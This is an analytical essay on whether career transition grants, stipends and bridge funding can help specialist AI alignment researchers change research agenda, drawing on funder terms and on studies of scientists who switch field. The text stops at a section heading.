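# Career transition grants for specialized alignment researchers

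## Transition grants and the funders behind them

AI alignment is research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Philanthropic funders support a good deal of this research through payments to organisations and individuals. One such payment is the career transition grant, which covers a person's living costs, and sometimes tuition or other expenses, while they change career or research direction. Funders have paid for such transitions since at least 2018. The typical recipient they describe is a newcomer, such as a programmer who wants to leave a software job to work on AI safety. It is much less clear whether these grants also help people who already work in alignment move from one line of research to another. That matters to funders deciding what to pay for and to researchers who have come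 to doubt their current line of work.

Alignment researchers work on several research agendas, each with its own questions, methods and standards of success. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and they test their explanations by experimenting on the network. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators. They design monitoring and restrictions that should hold even then, and test them by having a colleague or another model play the adversary. A specialist is a researcher whose skills, publications and reputation come mostly from one agenda.

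A stipend for a person with a plan can pay for any of three things:

- Entry is a move into alignment from study or from another occupation. A software engineer quits her job and spends six months learning interpretability.
- Redirection is a specialist's move from one alignment agenda to another. An interpretability researcher with several published papers spends six months learning to run control experiments.
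- Continuation lets a researcher carry on with the agenda they already have. The same interpretability researcher, with no contract for the next six months, gets paid to finish the project she is on.

The payment can look identical in all three cases, which differ in what the person was doing before the grant and will be doing afterwards. Funders do not always publish that information. For example, Open Philanthropy, the foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Adam Jermyn $19,231 for independent alignment research. Its short notice of the grant omits what he had worked on before, so from the notice alone the grant could be any of the three.

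Continuation also overlaps with bridge funding, which is short-term money for the gap between two posts or two grants. Organisations need it too. Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts budgets to distribute, lists $100,000 of bridge funding for Lyptus Research in April 2026 in its public ledger, *Where regrantors give*.

### From MIRI's stipends to BlueDot's grants

In June 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a retraining project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was then working mainly on the mathematical theory of alignment. It planned to give stipends, structure and guidance to "promising computer programmers and other technically proficient individuals" who were thinking of moving into AI safety, and it expected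 each transition to take three to six months. Open Philanthropy reported MIRI's reasoning that a stipend makes it easier for someone who already cares about the problem to leave a job and work on safety full-time. MIRI, rather than Open Philanthropy, would choose and support the participants.

The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, took applications directly from individuals. It was part of EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and pooled donations to make mostly small grants. Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each. That average covers new organisations and research projects as well as people changing career, so it is not the size of a typical transition grant. The fund appealed to individuals because anyone could apply at any time without an introduction.

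Open Philanthropy started its own programme for individuals in 2020, at first for early-career applicants and mainly for graduate study. It later opened the programme to people further on in their careers, made clear that it would also fund independent study and periods of exploration, and changed the name to match, though it still expected graduate study to take a large share of the grants. Under the current terms, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the programme is for people "at any career stage" who want to help reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and biology. It explicitly includes applicants already pursuing such careers.

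The examples on the same page give a narrower picture. Coefficient Giving describes nine applicants it would be open to funding. One is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and work on interpretability projects; another is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to explore careers in AI risk; a third is a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute. None of the nine is an alignment researcher who wants to move to a different part of the field. Coefficient Giving says the list is unordered and incomplete, but applicants read the examples to judge whether the programme is meant for people like them.

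BlueDot Impact, a UK organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has the newest of these programmes and publishes the most detailed terms. In November 2026 BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* offered between $20,000 and $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity. By then BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, a mean of about $63,000. The 2018 grant to MIRI would fund two people at that rate.

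In March 2026 BlueDot was still designing the selection process for *The Bridge*, which was to back people with a strong track record who were "ready to leave their current career". *The Bridge* looks like the forerunner of the Career Transition Grants. If it was, most of the $5.3 million went out in about eight months, a much faster pace than the Long-Term Future Fund's average of under $4 million a year for everything it supported. The April version of BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* was for people in its own network (course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members) and paid for learning, exploring and meeting people. By November applicants no longer needed a link to BlueDot, biosecurity was in scope, and the emphasis had moved from exploring towards producing something, such as a piece of research or policy work.

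Sustained transitions are among the most expensive things BlueDot funds. BlueDot's *Grants* lists four lines of funding, including the much smaller Rapid Grants. These go up to $20,000 but average about $3,200, with $4.3 million spread across 1,359 grants. That is enough to try something out for a few weeks, but not enough for a mid-career researcher with rent to pay to change agendas.

### What changed in 2026

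In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications to its programme jointly with BlueDot but make the final decisions itself. The notice was still up at the beginning of July. While the arrangement lasts, someone who applies to both funders may not get two independent evaluations.

The bigger change came in August, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) and warned that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

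One reason was that the fund had become less necessary. It had few peers in 2017, but other grantmakers have since set up high-volume programmes, and Parikh lists career transition grants among what they now fund. He also thinks good grantmaking is limited more by the ability to notice important and underrated ideas than by the time available to read applications. In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to develop that ability because they spend so little time doing research or building organisations. The fund had dealt with this by relying on part-time managers who did such work themselves, but by 2026 those managers had other projects they thought would do more good.

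The remaining reason concerns grants to individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism bore the legal and reputational risk of the fund's grants, and some of the grants Parikh was keenest on were awkward to make, including "grants to individuals rather than organisations". These took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to what the Centre could comfortably handle. He doesn't fault the Centre for this, but he no longer wanted to make that trade-off. He expects the successor fund to keep such grants in scope. Still, transition grants nearly always go to individuals, so they fall in the category he found troublesome.

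His first reason is convincing for people entering AI safety, such as programmers, since at least two funders now have programmes for them. It is weaker for researchers already in the field who want to change direction, because the programmes that have multiplied since 2017 are described as being for newcomers.

About $3.7 million was left in the fund. The outgoing managers kept control of roughly three quarters of it, to spend on existing applications and similar projects, and gave the rest as seed money to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new fund, announced it on 11 August 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Transformative AI Fund*. A full-time team runs it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant as $10,000 to $150,000 and invites both individuals and organisations to apply. But EA Funds justifies the fund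 by arguing that the field has built plenty of fellowships, courses and research programmes to develop people, and has done less to start the organisations that would employ them. If that is right, additional money should go to founders before people changing research direction. The new fund has no track record yet, and Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists it without having evaluated it.

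Most of the money that the old managers kept was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of those managers, launched in the summer of 2026. It combines the judgements of many people, using a method that earlier funds had used to distribute more than $100 million. Evaluators read applications and rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders decide which evaluators to follow and how much to rely on them, or rank projects themselves. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $3 million to give and would support a project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000.

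Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Individuals can apply, and the Long-Term Future Fund forwarded its open applications with the applicants' permission. The rounds are slow for someone between jobs. Applications that arrived by 22 August were due an answer around 22 October, and later ones around 22 January 2027. Some evaluators and experts have budgets to make small grants sooner, but Habryka warned that there would be few of these in the first round. A commenter on Parikh's post worried that, in so small a field, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people giving out the money. That could help a well-known specialist, or hurt her if the people who know her associate her with her old agenda.

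In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also called for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to *Open Thread 451* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A specialist who wants to change agendas may now find more money available for starting an organisation than for spending six months learning.

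### What the open programmes will pay for

The table covers programmes that took applications from individuals in the second half of 2026. It excludes fellowships with mentors and a set curriculum or project, which are a different kind of support.

| Programme | Stated purpose | What an individual can use the money for | Size of grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, career development and transition funding | Support careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks, at any career stage | Graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, exploration, postdocs, certificates, courses | No published range |
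| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | A full-time personal move into AI safety or biosecurity work | Producing research or policy work, testing a career path, filling a gap in skills, moving into a role; generally not a degree | $20,000–$200,000 |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Run a project, host an event or test an idea | The applicant's time, living costs, other resources | Up to $20,000 |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Early-stage work on transformative AI, mainly to reduce catastrophic risks | A new project; training for researchers or practitioners | Usually $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 |
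| Lightcone Commons | Help funders find projects and share the cost | Whatever the participating funders will support | Funders decide case by case |

A specialist could make a case under any of these. Coefficient Giving is the closest fit, since it accepts people already in the field and will pay for independent study and postdocs. BlueDot's wording fits less naturally, because someone who already works on alignment full-time isn't moving "into" the field, but a new research agenda is a career path to test, and methods they haven't learned are a gap in skills. EA Funds will pay to train researchers and doesn't specify which researchers or what training.

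Even so, none of the five has the stated aim of moving researchers between alignment agendas. The two closest cases are outside the table. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which pays outside researchers a monthly stipend to work on priority areas with mentors from the company. A specialist could use it to change agendas, but OpenAI does not present it that way. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding, does aim to move specialists. *Open Thread 451* quotes a plan to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. However, they would be moving into alignment from mathematics, and the institute will give them jobs rather than grants.

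In October 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours made the plainest call for redirection, though it came without funding. He urged staff at AI companies to ask whether events had overtaken their current project and to move immediately if it was no longer their best opportunity. The summary is in 80,000 Hours' *Archive*.

A month later his colleague Luisa Rodriguez made a much broader appeal in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urging people outside AI safety to enter the field. She asked them to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She drew on Claire Zabel, who investigated the MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy in 2018 and now leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios in which little time remains. Zabel reasons that if only a year is left and a switch takes three months, nine useful months remain, and each month of delay uses up more than a tenth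 of them.

Zabel recommends, among other work, safety research that can produce results quickly. Anyone who agrees has a reason to redirect specialists as well as recruit newcomers, because some of the people best able to do this research may be working on agendas that would take a decade. Whether it is worth paying them to move depends on how much they would lose by switching.

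## What a change of direction costs a specialist

Suppose the interpretability specialist who wants to move to AI control takes a year to learn the new methods. She gives up her salary for the year, along with the papers she would have written. Her reputation is for interpretability, so control researchers have less reason to read her drafts or recommend her for jobs. She may have to buy computing power that her old employer provided, and at the end of the year she may not find a post. Her switching cost is the total:

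switching cost = income lost + output lost + standing lost + compute and tools + risk of having no post

A stipend can pay for only part of this.

| Term | What it consists of | Can a stipend pay it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income lost | Months of relearning × the drop in monthly pay | Yes |
| Output lost | Results she would have produced in the old agenda, and slower work at first in the new one | No |
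| Standing lost | Reputation, collaborators and referees that belong to the old agenda | No |
| Compute and tools | Processor time, access to models, software | Only if the grant adds money for them |
| Risk of having no post | Chance of finding nothing × months of searching × monthly pay | Partly, if the money outlasts the training |

The total depends mostly on how long the specialist takes to retrain. If she needs three months instead of twelve, she loses a quarter as much income and has most of the year left to produce results. MIRI expected newcomers to need three to six months, and Claire Zabel's example of a switch took three, but neither figure measures how long a specialist needs. A stipend can pay her until it runs out, but it can't make up for the papers she didn't write while retraining, and her next employer or funder will probably look at her recent publications.

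Lost professional standing is harder to value in money. According to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers can raise their visibility within a particular community more effectively by specialising. That visibility gives a specialist more to lose when she changes direction, because the people who know her work best are in the community she is leaving.

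The field she wants to join may also be hard to enter. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018), a set of short expert reviews in the journal *Science*, reports that after a star scientist dies, the additional papers in the subfield are more likely to come from scientists who had not worked in it before. A disproportionate number of those papers become highly cited. Capable outsiders had apparently been staying away, and the review suggests that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept them out. A stipend helps with resources and pays for time to study, but it doesn't remove the social barrier, because the same people still referee the papers and do the hiring.

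The risk of having no post is partly outside her control too. EA Funds argues for its new fund on the grounds that the field has done more to train people than to start organisations that would employ them, and this applies to a retrained specialist as much as to a newcomer. Unlike most newcomers, she can return to interpretability, but then the grant will have funded a year away from it without a lasting change of direction.

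### What it took to move biomedical researchers

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) was one of the first attempts to measure how much money scientists want in return for changing direction. It studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists propose their own topics for many NIH grants, but the NIH also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications. Each call in the study set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as paediatric brain tumours or therapy for opioid abuse.

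When a funder calls for proposals on a specific topic, scientists who already work on it can apply with little extra effort. Those further away would have to change what they do, and may decide that the money isn't worth it. If Myers could measure how far each scientist would have to move, he could use their decisions to work out how much money they would need to move a given distance.

The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) dates the NIH data in his working paper to 2002–2009. According to the published paper's online appendix, the main model uses 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call, with roughly 140,000 potential applicants. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

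#### Measuring the distance

Myers compared the text of each call with the text of each scientist's earlier publications. He used an algorithm that Lin and Wilbur had developed in 2007 for finding related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, as follows:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

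The sum runs over every topic *j*, where *f*(*j*) is how common the topic is across all documents and λ(*j*, *x*) depends on how often it occurs in document *x*. Each document contributes a factor of √(1/*f*), so a shared topic counts in inverse proportion to how common it is. If "Zika" is a hundred times rarer than "virus", sharing "Zika" adds a hundred times as much to two papers' similarity as sharing "virus", other things being equal.

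Applicants can partly tailor their proposals to the work they already do. Myers accounted for this by comparing scientists' applications with their earlier publications. He used the result to predict how far non-applicants would have had to shift their research to apply.

The measure captures vocabulary and topics, which are only a proxy for skills. Two alignment researchers may both write about deception in language models while one works on interpretability and the other on control. If one of them switched to the other's agenda, the move could look short on this measure even if she had to learn most of the methods from scratch.

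Myers expresses distance in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is a small move. His example starts from a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and gives three possible next projects, all within virology and spaced one standard deviation apart: a trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

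#### Inferring the price

Myers assumed that scientists apply when they expect to gain more from the competition than it costs them to enter. He then estimated a model of this form:

chance of applying = effect of similarity + effect of the money on offer + effect of expected competition + effects of the call's other features

The price comes from comparing the first two effects. Suppose moving a call one step closer to a scientist's past work raises the chance of an application as much as adding $1 million to the call does. The scientist would then need about $1 million more to be equally willing to apply to a call one step further away.

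Competition complicates the comparison because a call may attract many scientists for reasons that don't appear in the data, and each of them then faces more rivals. Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and the scientist's similarity to the call. For each scientist, he then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the competition that scientist should have expected, and included that number in the final model. ACSH reports from the working paper that scientists treated one additional competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of award money.

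Similarity affected the chance of applying far more than money did. In the appendix models that standardise the variables and include expected competition, one standard deviation of similarity had three to six times the effect of one standard deviation of money. Similarity's effect was strongest among the closest matches. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, puts the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

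Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of Myers's working paper, which says that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more per year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year, close to the average first-year award of about $400,000 in the appendix. A small change therefore cost about three ordinary NIH grants on top of the one the scientist might have had anyway.

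In a later post for the London School of Economics, Myers wrote that a 30% change, which he describes as common in the data, costs roughly $4 million. ACSH equates a 30% change with the move that costs an extra $1 million a year, which would also come to $4 million over a typical four-year grant.

The $4 million is an expected sum, the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. ACSH puts that chance at one in five for these competitions, so the award would have to be $20 million. Myers notes that even $4 million is much more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants.

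#### What happened to the winners

Myers also asked whether the money changed what scientists did. Grant winners may differ from losers in ways that would affect their research even without the grant, so he compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

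That is about as long as the grants lasted. ACSH infers that many researchers went back to their main interests once the award ended, and Myers thinks a lasting change may take much larger sums. An NIH award paid for years of research on the new topic, whereas a transition grant usually ends around the time its recipient becomes able to do the new work. If her next salary has to come from her old agenda, she may go back to it much sooner than the NIH researchers did.

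Paying scientists to change direction may still be worthwhile. In the 2018 abstract, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. In the published version, he was more favourable, concluding that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants and that this may more than offset the additional cost. According to ACSH's account of the working paper, winners published 16–24% more, though in journals of no higher standing.

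Myers also observed that major science funders explicitly spend almost no money on subsidising the adjustment itself. He worried that the cost of moving might trap some scientists in work that is easy to fund and less useful to society, and he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let them change the focus of their laboratories. A transition grant for a specialist would serve nearly the same purpose.

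### From a laboratory budget to a stipend

Myers's $4 million is not comparable to BlueDot's maximum of $200,000, so the difference doesn't show that transition grants are twenty times too small.

Most importantly, the NIH money is for research. It pays for equipment and other project costs, and a scientist can't take it home. A dollar of research funding is therefore worth less to her than a dollar of personal income, and she will want more of them before she agrees to do something she would rather not do. A funder also can't apply the fourfold ratio to salaries, because a scientist with four times the research budget may have a bigger laboratory and run more complicated experiments, but she doesn't earn four times as much.

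Equipment also adds to the cost of changing direction. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A researcher moving from interpretability to AI control, however, mostly needs a computer, access to models and a budget for running them.

The two kinds of funding also reach different people. Myers estimated the price of a change of direction from the behaviour of everyone who could have applied to a call, nearly all of whom had no particular wish to change topic. People who apply for a transition grant have already decided that they want to move. They may have lost faith in their old agenda, which would make staying less attractive. Some will move for a stipend well below their current pay, and a few will move for nothing. A funder therefore has to consider how many recipients would have moved without a grant, as well as how little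 each grant costs.

Some of the NIH price may have compensated scientists for taking on unpopular topics rather than for moving away from their past work. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls partly to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may already have been avoiding those topics for other reasons. An alignment agenda that many researchers already find promising should need a smaller premium.

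Finally, NIH scientists could ignore a targeted call and propose a topic of their own in the open competition, so a targeted grant had to be more attractive than that option. An alignment researcher whose employer is happy for her to continue her current work also has a good alternative. Someone whose contract is ending or whose funder has lost interest in her agenda has a weaker one, so a smaller grant should be enough to persuade her to change direction.

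All of this suggests that the price of redirecting an alignment researcher is well below $4 million. It doesn't follow that every part of the cost is low:

- Equipment should cost less, because much of the work runs on ordinary computers or on processors that researchers can rent by the hour.
- Relearning may also cost less when the two agendas share tools. An interpretability researcher and a control researcher both write code to run experiments on language models, and much of that skill carries over. A move from experimental work to the mathematical theory of alignment would be much longer.
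- Compute may not be cheap. Some experiments require a large model and many runs, and a researcher who leaves an AI company may lose access to models that outsiders can't rent at any price.
- Income lost may be higher than in biomedicine, because AI companies compete for people with the same skills.
- Standing could go either way. Alignment is a small field, so control researchers may already know her. But in a small field there are also few people who can vouch for her competence in the new agenda, and few posts for her to fill.

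The direction of the effect Myers found probably applies to alignment better than his dollar figures do. Scientists responded much more to how close a new topic was to their existing work than to how much money was offered. If the same holds in alignment, a funder can redirect more researchers on a fixed budget by paying for moves to nearby topics. Whether those moves are more valuable than longer ones depends on the research agendas.

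### How work fares after a switch

A researcher who changes direction may also do worse research afterwards. The best-known evidence is *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). According to the summary in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), the study found that researchers who moved from one research community to another had less success in publishing and received fewer citations. Hill and colleagues also found support for the explanation that researchers leave their expertise, reputation and professional networks behind in the old community. Reputation and networks correspond to standing in the sum above, while expertise determines how long relearning takes and how much output is lost.

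Xiang and colleagues studied whether people face a penalty for changing subject even before they have much of a reputation to lose. They analysed all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large US public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the size of each move using published estimates of how much subjects differ, based on the text of about ten million abstracts.

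Applicants who moved further from their previous subject were less likely to be admitted. After allowing for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's previous university and demographic characteristics, the average move between subjects lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. That is a relative fall of 5.3%, about the same as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The effect is small, but these applicants had no established career to abandon, so something other than lost standing must explain at least part of it. Xiang and colleagues suggest missing training or a perceived lack of fit.

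The effect after admission was larger. At any given time, students who had made an average-sized move were 10.7% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as much and received about as many citations. There was no good evidence that changing subject makes exceptional success more likely. Students who moved were no more likely to reach the top fifth of their cohort for citations, though one measure out of three showed a slight advantage in reaching the top fifth for number of publications.

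For a funder, the delay matters more than the admissions penalty. These students had years to learn a new subject and still tended to take longer, although they could eventually publish as well as their peers. A specialist on a one-year stipend has much less time. But she already knows how to do research, and moving between two alignment agendas is likely to be a smaller change than many moves between academic subjects.

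Applicants who had a referee in their target field seemed to suffer a much smaller penalty for moving, by about three quarters. The difference was statistically significant on both of the researchers' alternative measures of distance, but not on their main one. An applicant with a referee in the new field has usually worked or studied with that person, so greater knowledge of the subject may explain some of the difference. Even so, a respected control researcher who vouches for an interpretability specialist could plausibly reduce the loss of standing, which money doesn't affect.

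#### Why productive scientists sometimes switch more

Another study suggests the opposite, at least for older scientists. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* compares how often scientists change topic with how many papers they publish. The most productive tenth switch less than scientists overall in the first twelve years of their careers, but more later on. The pattern holds when the comparison leaves out productive scientists whose papers receive few citations.

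This doesn't necessarily contradict a penalty for moving, because the studies measure different things. The topic-switching study counts how often scientists change topic, and a scientist can switch often between neighbouring topics, or back and forth between two she knows well. The pivot studies measure moves to another community or subject. A scientist may therefore benefit from working on several topics and still suffer when she leaves for a field where nobody knows her.

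Output may also affect whether scientists switch topics. The topic-switching study suggests that young scientists may change topic because their current one is uninteresting or too difficult to make progress in. In that case, low output causes the switch. Later in a career, success may make switching easier, because a scientist with a secure post, a large group and a strong reputation can start on a new topic while her colleagues continue with the old one. Neither correlation shows what would happen to a particular researcher if a funder paid her to move.

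Alignment is a young field, and many of its specialists are probably in the first twelve years of their research careers, when researchers who change direction tend to be less productive. They also lack the large group that would let them work on two agendas at once. Hill's findings are therefore the more cautious guide for a specialist who changes direction. She should plan for her work to get less attention for a while, and a funder shouldn't treat a thin publication record in the first year as proof that she chose badly.

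Citations also measure only part of what an alignment funder cares about. If a researcher moves from an agenda that has become less useful to one that matters more, her papers could receive fewer citations and still do more good. Xiang and colleagues make a related point about science in general, that a change of subject can benefit a research community while leaving the person who makes it worse off. This is the best argument for subsidising redirection, because without a subsidy researchers will move less than would be best for the field.

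### A budget for one year

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's rule of thumb for paying individuals was to take what the person could earn in industry and subtract 30%. For people who would be self-employed, it then added 20–40%.

For a researcher earning $200,000 in industry, the first step gives $140,000 a year. Adding 30%, the middle of the range, brings it to $182,000. Adding 20% would bring it to $168,000, and adding 40% would bring it to $196,000.

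A researcher who gives up a $200,000 salary to become self-employed on $182,000 loses more than the $18,000 difference, because she has to pay for things that an employer would otherwise cover on top of her salary, such as health insurance, pension contributions and some taxes. If those cost her $42,000, she has $140,000 left, which is $60,000 less than her old salary.

The table completes the calculation for a full year of relearning. The pay figures follow the rule. The $20,000 compute budget and the one in four chance of six months without pay at the end are assumptions for illustration.

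| Cost | Amount | Covered by the grant | Left uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Costs of self-employment | $42,000 | $42,000 | $0 |
| Compute and tools | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Risk of having no post | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Output lost | No market price | None | All of it |
| Standing lost | No market price | None | All of it |
| Total with a price | $287,000 | $182,000 | $105,000 |

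A grant that is generous by the field's standards therefore leaves the researcher to pay more than a third of the priced cost. A funder could remove $20,000 of this by adding a compute budget. The $25,000 is an average, since she has a one-in-four chance of losing $100,000 of pay and otherwise loses nothing. That risk is hard to take for someone with a mortgage or children, and adding $25,000 to every stipend would cover only a quarter of the loss if it happened.

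Halving the relearning time to six months helps more than most adjustments to the rate. The specialist then loses $30,000 in salary, and the grant costs the funder $91,000. At the full rate, the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of roughly $42,000 would last less than three months, and BlueDot's average of about $63,000 would last just over four. A grant at BlueDot's ceiling would last about thirteen months.

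The rule suits some specialists better than others because it starts from industry pay. On a literal reading, it would give someone who earns $120,000 at a nonprofit but could earn $200,000 in industry a grant of $140,000 before the addition for self-employment, which is $20,000 more than her current pay. Her main losses would be in output and standing, and she would risk having no post. Someone leaving a company would face the same losses and risk, plus a pay cut.

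The gap is even wider for the highest-paid specialists, who should expect to lose much more than 30% of their pay. Under the formula, a researcher who earns $600,000 at an AI company would receive $420,000, or $546,000 with the 30% addition. But the fund manager who described the rule cautioned that the fund did not apply it to very high salaries.

On these terms the researcher is paying to move, whereas the NIH offered scientists extra laboratory funding to change topic. A grant like this is unlikely to persuade someone who is content with her agenda. It can help a specialist who already wants to leave but can't afford a year without pay, provided she can cover the remaining $60,000 from savings or a partner's income, or live on less.

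## Choosing between a stipend, a bridge, a fellowship and a project grant

Funders can support a specialist who is changing research agenda with an unrestricted stipend, bridge funding, a mentored fellowship or a project grant. These meet different needs, so the right choice depends on what she lacks. A specialist with a year's pay saved could still handle the change badly, because she may have nobody to tell her which problems in the new field are worth attempting and nobody there to recommend her afterwards.

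### A stipend with no strings attached

An unrestricted stipend covers income and lets the recipient decide what to work on. She can read for two months, try a project, drop it and try another. This freedom is most useful to someone who isn't sure which research area to move into. A researcher who has lost faith in interpretability may need to try both control and the mathematical theory of alignment before she commits to either, and a fellowship or project grant would make her choose first.

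The stipend works best for a researcher who already has a contact in the new field. If a control researcher has promised to meet her every week and let her join a project, for example, income is most of what she lacks. Without such a contact, she may spend months on a question that control researchers settled a year ago, and she will still have no one among them who can give her a reference.

The most likely failure is that the researcher drifts back to her old agenda, and the grant pays for her existing work instead of the change of field it was meant to fund. She has half-finished interpretability papers, collaborators who want them done, and no supervisor in the new field waiting for anything. Finishing the papers is the easiest way to have something to show when the money runs out.

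Paying for an adviser might help with this, but a bigger stipend wouldn't do much. Two hours a week with a control researcher for six months would cost $7,800, assuming a rate of $150 an hour. The specialist's stipend for the same six months would be $91,000 at the rate worked out above.

### Bridge funding and the damage a gap can do

Even a short gap in funding can push researchers out of their jobs for good. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to the staff of biomedical laboratories when NIH money arrives late. It focuses on the R01, the NIH's most common research grant, which usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it.

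Tham and his co-authors included only grants that the NIH renewed, so every laboratory eventually got its money, though some got it late. They counted a laboratory as interrupted if more than 30 days passed between the old funding period and the new one. About a fifth of the grants had such a gap, and the median gap was 88 days.

Payment records from 33 research universities showed whom each laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired. The researchers linked these people to US tax and census records. The sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

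effect of a gap = change among people in interrupted laboratories − change among people in uninterrupted laboratories

The comparison is between people whose grants expired in the same year, and it is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Their employment had moved in parallel before the grants expired, which supports that assumption. The interrupted single-grant laboratories also don't appear to have been weaker, since they had published about 12 papers a year, against 9 for the others. Adjusting for how many times each laboratory had to resubmit its application barely changed the employment results.

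In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, and the effect lasted at least five years. In laboratories without a gap, the share with no US job rose from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later, so a gap added more than a third to the normal increase. The effect was larger for postdocs and graduate students, at 6.1 points.

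About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a funding gap appear to have left the country, and Tham and colleagues attribute 87% of the effect to people who were not publishing. Those who kept working in the US earned about 20% less than their peers in labs without a funding gap.

The study found no clear effect on the employment of faculty, many of whom have long-term university contracts. It also found no clear effect in laboratories with several R01s, where the head could move salaries from one grant to another. This is a reason for an alignment researcher to prefer two overlapping grants to one larger grant, which would end all the funding at once.

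Longer gaps did no more harm than shorter ones. Interruptions of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US job by 4.5 percentage points, while the estimate for longer ones was 1.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earnings fell by similar amounts in both groups. Tham and his co-authors infer that universities struggle to bridge even short gaps. The laboratory heads they interviewed expected any bridge money to be too small to keep their staff. A grants administrator said that universities were more likely to provide it for one-off purchases such as equipment than for salaries.

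Some of the harm from a funding gap may come from uncertainty, because nobody in the laboratory knows at the start whether the gap will last one month or six. One laboratory head described a technician who had already moved to a new job by the time the grant came through. A bridge grant is therefore much more useful if the funder promises it before the old funding ends.

#### What a bridge is worth

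An alignment specialist at a nonprofit that depends on one grant is in much the same position as a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory. At $182,000 a year, three months of bridge funding would cost $45,500, a quarter of the cost of a year's retraining.

A bridge looks more expensive when measured per researcher kept. If alignment specialists react to a funding gap as the postdocs and graduate students did, and a bridge prevents the whole effect, a funder would have to bridge about 16 people, at a total cost of roughly $750,000, to keep one in work who would otherwise have dropped out. The bridge wouldn't change whether the other 15 stayed or left, though it would spare some of them a worse job or lower pay. A funder who can tell which specialists are about to leave should spend much less per researcher kept.

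A three-month bridge can keep a specialist in alignment without changing what she works on. If she is waiting for a new interpretability grant, she will probably spend the time on interpretability, and it may be too short to learn a research agenda far from her own. But it is long enough for her to turn down the first job in her old field and apply for others. It also suits a researcher who already has an offer from a control team that can't start paying her until the spring.

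### Whether fellowships fit a specialist

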